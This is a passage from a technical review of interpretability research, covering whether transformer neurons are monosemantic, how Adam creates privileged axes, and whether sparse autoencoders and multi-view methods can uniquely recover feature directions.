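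LayerNorm did not cause the extreme values. Replacing it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates, and so treats every direction alike, made them, if anything, slightly more common. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss.

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers that read from and write to it. These models all performed about as well as the ordinary model.

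| Rotations during training | Values in the stream | Values in the coordinates the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many extreme values | The same coordinates |
| One rotation shared by all layers | Close to Gaussian | Many extreme values |
| A different rotation for every read and write | Close to Gaussian | Slightly more extreme values than a Gaussian |

The extreme values therefore follow the coordinates in which the layers store their weights. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves the first weight three times as far as the second, but Adam's first step moves both equally. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam's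 first step follows the gradient exactly. So the direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent.

This was an argument by elimination, but there is now more direct evidence. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, excess kurtosis rises above 100 with Adam and stays near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The optimiser can therefore favour particular axes even when the architecture does not. Those axes need not be meaningful, since high kurtosis shows only that some coordinates are unusual.

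### The case against neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this neuron in arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The median neuron in the small language model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Another 2023 project, from OpenAI, used a language model to explain neurons and found only about 1.7 percent of them interpretable.

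The usual explanation was superposition, although a rotation of the features away from the neuron axes would have the same effect. In either case, the neurons would be the wrong directions, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders.

Superposition may be common in the residual stream and still be rare among neurons. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all write to the same 4,096-dimensional stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream than among neurons, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The extra work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit.

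### The challenge in 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata reconsidered a circuit found with Chris Olah in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The two researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination, but none do.

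Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent of the new network's neurons were. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things together.

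In a language model, an MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In a gated MLP, the activation can be negative, and the neuron then adds a vector in the opposite direction. Cammarata therefore counts each sign separately, as a pole of the neuron. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

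These percentages depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single job that was extended to a related phrase, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the audit includes. The result is not directly comparable with the 1.7 percent from 2023 because the models, tools and criteria were different.

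In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in these groups to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. The team also traced which earlier neurons activated a given neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic.

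They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether these predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though closely related passages would have been a harder test. In a more demanding experiment, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

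Sparse activity is evidence for the neuron axes, because a random rotation would spread a few strong activations over all the neurons. But other directions could still be sparser. In the cat-and-car example, a picture of a car activates both neurons of the second network but only one neuron of the first. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders.

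### Looking at what neurons write

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs for the same reason. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) use this example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* to argue that researchers should look at a neuron's output as well as its inputs. They read the outputs with the J-lens, which estimates what an internal vector contributes to the model's later predictions. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across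 most of the network.

This result doesn't show that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one context and a different one in another without ever contributing both at once. The J-lens is also imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noisy gradients from some parts of the text corrupt the average it relies on, and that removing most of them gives more reliable readings.

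Neurons are useful in practice but not always the best directions for a given task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but the neurons' output vectors steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods.

### Replies to the new results

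Even a small share of a large model's neurons can be a lot to interpret. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

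| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues studied also looks less sparse if we count its shared expert, a group of neurons active for every token, because it then keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. These results make a full explanation of a prediction longer, but they don't contradict the claim that individual neurons have one job. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90 percent estimate.

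Another reply concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would still work on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen.

### What clean neurons would not settle

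If nearly every neuron represented one feature, researchers studying the same model would have a shared set of directions for its MLP layers. They might still describe the neurons differently, but they would not need to fit a rotation or a dictionary to find the directions.

Two models could still have different neurons. Cammarata's smaller image classifiers have one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones have separate neurons for specific kinds. The neurons are clean in both, but relabelling can't turn one set into the other. Two networks of equal size could also differ. One might have neurons for formality and legal content, while the other has neurons for formality and for legal content beyond what formality would predict.

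Neurons with a clear function need not match the true factors behind the data either. The neuron that adds "John" groups a password cracker with an evangelist, which helps predict the next word, but the two have little in common except a name.

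## Can directions be recovered when there are more features than dimensions?

Even if every MLP neuron represented a single feature, the residual stream could still hold more features than it has dimensions. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, so their output directions can't all be linearly independent, let alone perpendicular. Sparse dictionary learning, unlike standard ICA, allows more features than dimensions. It assumes that only a few features are active at once, rather than that features are statistically independent.

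Sparse coding models each activation as x = Dz. The K columns of D are feature directions in d dimensions, with K larger than d. The code z gives the amount of each feature, and at most k of its entries are nonzero. Without that limit, as in any other factorisation, we could replace D with DM⁻¹ and z with Mz for any invertible K×K matrix M without changing x.

### Three directions in a plane

In the earlier example of superposition, three feature directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active at a time, a plot of many activations shows three lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of three directions has to use the same three lines, because a single direction must explain all the activations on each line.

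If a remix replaces w₁ with w₁ + w₂, an activation equal to w₁ becomes (w₁ + w₂) − w₂, which has two nonzero coefficients instead of one. The only remixing matrices M that never add nonzero coefficients are those that just reorder and rescale the features. If every direction has length 1, only their order and signs remain unknown.

This breaks down if two features can be active at once. Since w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, the same activation could come from the first two features or from a negative amount of the third alone. If negative amounts are forbidden, every activation has exactly one code. But the dictionary is ambiguous, because any three directions that surround the origin can produce every point in the plane from two nonnegative amounts. So unique codes for a given dictionary don't imply that the dictionary is unique.

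### When is the answer unique?

Suppose first that we know D. If two codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. The codes must be equal if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent. This holds exactly when the spark of D, the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, exceeds 2k. Three directions in a plane have a spark of 3, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

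Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, point out that computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers use substitutes. The simplest is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. In a linearly dependent set, the other directions must cancel the one with the largest coefficient, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. The set must therefore have at least 1 + 1/μ members, and codes are unique if μ is less than 1/(2k − 1). (Wang and colleagues give a looser condition, μ(k − 1) < 1, but the three directions above satisfy it for k = 2 and still allow two codes.)

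Coherence is easy to compute, but the condition on it is too strict. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and k = 40 active features, μ would have to be below 0.013, but some pair of directions must have a cosine of at least 0.033. No dictionary of this size can meet the condition for k above 15. Shi and colleagues note that conditions of this type generally guarantee recovery only for up to about √d active features.

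The restricted isometry property is less strict about individual pairs of directions. It requires the squared length of Dz to be within a factor of 1 ± δ of the squared length of z, for every code z with up to 2k nonzero amounts. If δ is less than 1, codes with up to k nonzero amounts are unique, and small errors in an activation cause only small errors in its code. Checking this property for the same dictionary would require examining about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes checking only the combinations of features that occur in the data.

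When D is also unknown, we can recover the directions only if the features occur in varied combinations. If features 1 and 2 are always active together, we can find the plane they span but not the two directions within it. If feature 1 sometimes occurs with feature 2 and sometimes with feature 3, and the three directions are independent, the activations lie on two planes that meet along feature 1's direction. We can find that direction by intersecting the planes, much as we locate a scene point by intersecting two lines of sight.

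*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that combines these requirements. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations exactly, they differ only in the order and scale of their directions. The set that the theorem provides contains more than 10¹⁹⁰ activations for K = 4,096 and k = 40, though far fewer might be enough.

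| Condition | What it requires | Can we check it on a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Spark above 2k | Every set of 2k directions is independent | Not for a large dictionary |
| Coherence below 1/(2k − 1) | Every pair is nearly perpendicular | Yes, but large dictionaries fail |
| Restricted isometry | Every set of 2k directions roughly preserves length | No, there are too many sets |
| Approximate restricted isometry | The same, only for combinations that occur | Partly, by sampling |
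| Varied combinations | No two features always occur together | Partly, from the learned codes |

Even the sampled version has a gap, because Nelson and colleagues measure the average deviation in the lengths, while the theorem depends on the largest deviation.

### How sparse autoencoders depart from the theory

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both parts of the model by gradient descent. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets most entries of the result to zero. Its decoder multiplies this code, whose entries are called latents, by D. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries, while older SAEs apply ReLU and add a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents to the training loss.

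Song and colleagues' theorem requires perfect reconstruction, which trained SAEs don't achieve. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, a TopK SAE had a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to length 1.

The encoder is also very simple for the task of finding the best sparse code, which is a hard search problem. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on simulated data, compared which latents were active, and found that the encoders caused most of the disagreement. The number of latents active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in either, was 0.49 with the SAEs' own encoders but 0.91 when a standard search algorithm computed the codes from the same dictionaries.

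Most SAEs allow only nonnegative amounts, so a quantity that varies in both directions may need two latents with opposite directions. Such a pair has the highest possible coherence, so the classical theory does not cover it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, for a single quantity and a small penalty, the best dictionary has one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and an opposite pair otherwise.

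Nobody knows how many features a real network has, and the wrong dictionary size reduces consistency. Song and colleagues simulated data with 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true directions, but the average between latents from separate runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature. With 800 features and 80 latents, the averages were 0.75 and 0.60.

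Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages the properties their theorem requires. This is a reason to expect some consistency, but it doesn't guarantee any for an SAE that has those properties only approximately.

### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one across the two SAEs to maximise the average cosine, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

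Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Training more SAEs on Pythia only slowly reduced the share of latents unique to one SAE. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in one appeared in none of the others.

Latents without a partner were harder to interpret on average, but many were not noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A description of this latent predicted its activity well, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. Someone who trained only the second SAE might have missed it.

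Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched decoder directions. This average depended strongly on how often the latents were active. It was 0.51 for latents active at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. They also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

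### Changing the size of the dictionary

If SAEs found a fixed list of features, a larger SAE should find the same features as a smaller one, plus some that the smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small with eight SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some latents reduced the error because they carried new information. For example, the 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the 768-latent SAE had a cosine similarity above about 0.3 with it. Other latents increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, so Leask and colleagues had to replace the old latents with them.

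Some of the duplicates resembled several old latents at once. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one. This makes the codes sparser without capturing any new colours or shapes.

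Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four for each direction, and explained 55 percent of the variance. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. This is good evidence that SAEs of different sizes divide up the same information differently. But as Shi and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which division the network uses, because reconstructing directions doesn't test the network's behaviour.

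### Why do the studies disagree?

Shi and colleagues also describe a control in which Leask and colleagues changed only the seed. This gave the highest agreement of all.

| Study | Model | Latents | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | Any decoder direction in the other SAE has a cosine of at least 0.7 | 94% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |
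| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |

The results use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that every pair has 0.80, or that four fifths have 0.95 and the rest 0.20. In one comparison, 83 percent of Song and colleagues' pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference from Paulo and Belrose's result.

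Dictionary size probably explains some of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so their result shows achievable rather than typical consistency. Longer training increased overlap for Paulo and Belrose, but it can't explain the difference, because they trained on 16 times as many tokens as Song and colleagues and still found less agreement.

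Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M. Different models and training settings may explain the disagreement, but neither study isolates the cause.

Latents that change between runs may still carry information that stays the same. Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction in the latents that reappeared between runs. The other latents lay mostly in low-dimensional subspaces that also reappeared, even though the directions within them did not. We would expect this if some features usually occurred together, because the data would then determine their plane but not their separate directions.

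### Stable dictionaries, unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs with identical dictionaries can encode the same activation differently. For example, a TopK SAE with k = 2 might have four feature directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, and also the third plus the fourth. One encoder could therefore activate features 1 and 2, while another activated features 3 and 4. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients would favour the second code, since 2 is less than 2.8, but TopK allows either because both use two features.

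The theorem establishes only that such dictionaries exist. Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result that doesn't require perfect reconstruction. Two SAEs must have nearly the same directions and codes, up to a signed permutation, if reconstruction is accurate, the approximate restricted isometry property holds, and the codes are varied enough. While checking the proof with the proof assistant Lean, they found that one assumption about the variety of the codes was too weak and replaced it.

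Unlike the standard design, the identifiable SAE lets latents take negative values, so it doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions. It also penalizes overlap between features that are active together. In one version, the encoder also refines its answer over five steps. On simulated data with 4,096 random directions, this version was almost perfectly stable, with an average cosine of 0.999 between matched directions, compared with 0.606 for a TopK SAE.

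The results on Pythia-160M are much less clear. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above. The last column is an estimate, based on the reported overlap, of how many of the 40 active latents are the same in both runs.

| SAE | Squared error | Average cosine of matched directions | Active latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 23 |
| Negative amounts allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 31 |
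| Penalty on overlap | 0.179 | 0.858 | 28 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 22 |

Allowing negative amounts accounts for all of the improvement in stability, and the other two changes reduce it. On Pythia, neither version of the identifiable SAE has both lower error and better stability, although Nelson and colleagues describe their SAEs as having both. The same is true for the image model they tested, but there the overlap penalty did make the codes more stable. They suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

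The differences in stability had little effect on the results of one practical test. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect known properties of a text were about 91 percent accurate with all four SAEs.

### Putting the features in order

Another approach removes the arbitrary order of the latents. Wang and colleagues train an ordered SAE so that the first latent alone, the first two, the first three and so on each reconstruct the activations as well as possible. This extends the Matryoshka SAE, which does the same for a few groups of latents.

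Wang and colleagues state a theorem that this recovers every feature exactly, from most to least frequent, if the spark condition holds and all amounts are nonnegative. The proof assumes that the best order is by frequency. But the training objective favors latents that reduce the squared error most. Suppose two perpendicular features never occur together, and one is active half the time with strength 1 and the other a fifth of the time with strength 2. Leaving out the first adds 0.5 to the average squared error and leaving out the second adds 0.8, so the rarer feature should come first.

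In a simulation where all features had similar strengths, the ordered SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE was more stable than the Matryoshka SAEs for the leading latents but less stable on average. A fixed order makes two dictionaries easier to compare, but it removes only an ambiguity that matching already handles. It may not help with latents that have no counterpart in the other run.

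### Feature splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In an Anthropic study, a latent for text in the base64 encoding split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In feature absorption, a broad latent remains but stops responding to some of its examples because a narrower latent responds to them instead.

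Both can lower the training loss even if the network represents the broad property in a simple way. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active with strength 1 for a labrador. In an SAE with these two directions, the latent activations sum to 2 for each labrador. If the second latent points halfway between them instead, it can represent a labrador by itself with an activation of 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, and a TopK SAE uses one fewer of its k active latents. The "dog" latent then responds to every dog except labradors.

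Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet in SAEs that penalise the total activation of their latents. These conditions rule out a latent that is active only when another latent is. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" in their ordinary senses, but it can contain "labrador" and "dogs other than labradors".

The same argument applies whenever an activation uses two latents, because a single latent pointing straight at the activation would need a smaller amount than the two combined. With enough latents, the lowest loss gives every distinct direction in the data its own latent. Splitting therefore continues after the SAE reaches the network's true features. Shi and colleagues describe a simulation with only two true features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

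Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE for GPT-2 Small. Among 3,700 latents, no pair violated them on text like the training data, but some pairs did on code and on French and German text. This suggests that the SAE was close to optimal for its training data. It also means the features can look well organised because the SAE's objective favours that organisation, whatever the network does.

Absorption occurs in real SAEs. Shi and colleagues recount that, in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, David Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short". Another latent, specific to that word, carried the information about its first letter. Removing this second latent lowered the score for the correct letter by more than 6 relative to other letters, while removing any other latent changed this difference by less than 0.5.

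### Agreement on features the network does not use

Two SAEs can learn similar features because their training started from the same point. Shi and colleagues report that the archetypal SAE, one SAE design, appears stable because its runs share a starting point, and that it has no advantage when the runs start independently. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had the same random seed. They warn that this probably inflated the similarity found earlier between the features of SAEs for neighbouring layers.

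Runs with independent starting points still share the same objective, so they can all produce the same mistake. In the labrador example, every run could find "dogs other than labradors", even if the network uses one direction for all dogs. More runs would not reveal the mistake, just as they would not with ICA on formality and legal content.

Changing a feature can test whether the network uses it. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found meaningful features in networks trained on artificial languages, but changing those features did not have the intended effects. Training with a modified objective produced features with predictable effects, at least in that simple setting.

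*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds and testing whether each feature is necessary, sufficient and specific. A feature is necessary if removing it eliminates the corresponding concept from the model's responses, sufficient if activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and specific if it has no unrelated effects. The absorbed "dog" latent would fail the necessity test, because the network could still recognise a labrador as a dog with that latent switched off.

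## Does adding more views or more networks remove the ambiguity?

Adding photographs beyond the second does not reduce the projective ambiguity, because each new camera matrix can absorb the projective transformation H. In some statistical models, though, a third view is enough to determine the individual factors behind the data, so what the views have in common matters more than how many there are.

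### Repeating the recordings

The first matrix example had two recordings, (5, 10) and (5, 5), of two patterns, (2, 1) and (1, 3). Any invertible M gave another pair of patterns that fitted equally well. Suppose the analyst repeats both recordings in a second session, in which the first pattern is twice as strong and the second is unchanged. The new recordings are (7, 11) and (9, 7).

The tables for the two sessions are X₁ = DA and X₂ = DSA, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The amounts A cancel if we compute

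X₂X₁⁻¹ = DSD⁻¹.

This matrix has rows (2.2, −0.4) and (0.6, 0.8). It doubles (2, 1), leaves (1, 3) unchanged, and changes the direction of every vector except multiples of these two. The analyst can therefore find both patterns, but not their order or scale.

The rival patterns (2, 1) and (3, 4) still fit both tables, but the amount of the first would have to go from −2 to −1 in one recording and from 1 to 3 in the other. That contradicts the assumption that a session changes a pattern's strength by the same factor in every recording. A new session adds only one unknown number per pattern, while a new photograph adds an unknown matrix. New sessions help only if the two patterns change by different factors. If both had doubled, X₂ would be 2X₁, and more sessions like it would add nothing.

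Stacking the tables gives a three-way table, or tensor, T = Σᵣ aᵣ ⊗ bᵣ ⊗ cᵣ. Its entry in position (i, j, k) is the sum over r of aᵣ(i)bᵣ(j)cᵣ(k). Here aᵣ is a pattern, bᵣ holds its amounts in the recordings and cᵣ its strengths in the sessions. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number k such that every k of them are linearly independent. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that a sum of R terms is unique, up to order and scale, if the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

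k_a + k_b + k_c ≥ 2R + 2.

In the example, all three ranks are 2 and R is 2, so the condition just holds. If both patterns had doubled, k_c would be 1 and it would fail. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, bases a shorter proof on the eigenvector calculation above and notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition allows more components than dimensions. For example, a 10 × 10 × 10 tensor can meet it with up to 14 components. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) points out that a matrix, by contrast, has a unique decomposition only if its rank is 1 or we add a strong condition such as orthogonality.

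The same mathematics applies to hidden categories. Suppose patients belong to one of two unknown types, and three yes-or-no tests are independent within each type. Two tests give three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the share of the first type and each type's chance of a positive result on each test. With three tests, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) used Kruskal's theorem in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* to prove that, with enough tests for the number of types, such models are identifiable up to relabelling the types, except at exceptional parameter values.

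Here too, having more independent measurements than unknowns does not guarantee that the unknowns can be determined. Allman and her co-authors cite a model of Goodman's with three types and four yes-or-no tests, which has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies. The set of frequencies the model can produce has only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings of the unknowns give the same frequencies.

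### Views that mix the factors nonlinearly

A single curved mixture of independent sources has many solutions, but a second view can remove most of them. Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019), in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, considered two instruments that each record the same independent sources through a different unknown smooth, invertible function. In one version, noise affects each source separately before the second instrument records it. They train a classifier to tell matched pairs of recordings from mismatched ones. The quantity it has to learn is

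log p(x₁, x₂) − log p(x₁)p(x₂),

which splits into a sum with one term per source. If the classifier also has this form, and the data and training are ideal, its components recover the sources up to order and a separate invertible rescaling of each.

The proof requires the views to be sufficiently distinct, meaning that the distribution of the noisy source must change in enough ways as the true source changes. An identical second view would fail this condition. A view with additive Gaussian noise would also fail if there are at least two sources, because the second derivative of the noise's log density is constant. When both views are noisy, the method recovers each source only together with its noise. Extra views help in this case. For noise that is additive and independent between views, Gresele and colleagues give conditions under which an unlimited number of views determines each source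 up to scale and shift.

Real factors are often dependent, and a view may record only some of them. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) allow both, provided each view determines the factors it depends on. They prove that encoders trained to agree across a set of views, while keeping their outputs spread out, recover the block of factors those views share. The factors within a block can still be mixed by any smooth invertible function.

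Overlapping blocks can narrow this down. In their example, four views depend on different sets of six factors:

| View | Factors it depends on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |

Views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, while views 1 and 3 share 1, 2, 3 and 4. We can recover both of these blocks and therefore their overlap, which is factors 1, 2 and 3. Since all four views share 1 and 2, we can then isolate factor 3, but only if it is independent of the other two. Because factors 1 and 2 appear together in every view, we can replace them with any smooth invertible mixture of the two, and every view's unknown function can absorb the change, just as every camera absorbs H. Adding more views that contain both factors would not separate them.

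In simulations with independent factors, the learned blocks predicted the shared factors almost perfectly and the others not at all. Separating individual factors in images was harder. On a score where 1 means complete separation, the method reached 0.42 on pictures of a robot arm, compared with 0.11 for an earlier method, and 0.30 on rendered objects, compared with 0.09.

Even a great many pairs can leave the full GL(d) ambiguity. *Equivariance by Contrast* (Schmidt, Schneider and Bethge, 2025) uses groups of pairs, and within each group the same unknown transformation, such as a rotation, turns the first member of every pair into the second. The method recovers the hidden vectors x only up to an unknown invertible linear map L, because replacing x with Lx and each transformation R with LRL⁻¹ fits the pairs equally well. On simulated rotations in three dimensions, the best linear map from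 the learned vectors explained 99.7 percent of the variance in the true ones. This result agrees with the theory, but it does not single out any axes. In the example with two sessions, by contrast, S was diagonal, and most choices of L would have made it non-diagonal.

### Networks as views

Suppose several networks represent the same d hidden quantities f, each in its own coordinates, so that their activations are A₁f, A₂f and so on. For any invertible matrix M, replacing f with Mf and each Aᵢ with AᵢM⁻¹ leaves all the activations unchanged. This has the same form as the camera equation, and it holds for any number of networks.

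The map A₂A₁⁻¹ converts the first network's activations into the second's and does not depend on M. Relative alignment means finding this map, which we can estimate by giving both networks the same inputs. Absolute identification means finding which axes of f are the features. M can change those axes without changing any of the maps between networks.

The two are easy to confuse in discussions of the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They found that the representations of vision and language models become more similar as the models grow, and suggested that these models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

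Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved a version of this in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give related inputs similar vectors while keeping the vectors spread out. Suppose one JEPA learns from images and another from text. If their pairs of related inputs correspond to the same pairs of situations in the world, and the best solution is unique up to a rotation, then the two representations differ only by a rotation or reflection.

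The experiments measured what fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in a text model and in the image model DINOv2. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts about the same image, scored 0.184, which is impressive given that the much larger language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.154. But both text models share fewer than two neighbours in ten with DINOv2 on average, whereas two representations that differed only by a rotation would share all ten.

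Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the uniqueness assumption can fail in exactly the case that motivates the theorem. Suppose the world has three equally likely scenes, a beach, a forest and a street, and every training pair consists of two captions of the same scene. One network with a one-dimensional output could assign the scenes 1.22, −1.22 and 0, while another assigned them 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both networks are optimal, because their outputs have mean zero and variance 1 and are identical for both captions in a pair. But the two networks' outputs are uncorrelated, so changing the sign of one would not make them match.

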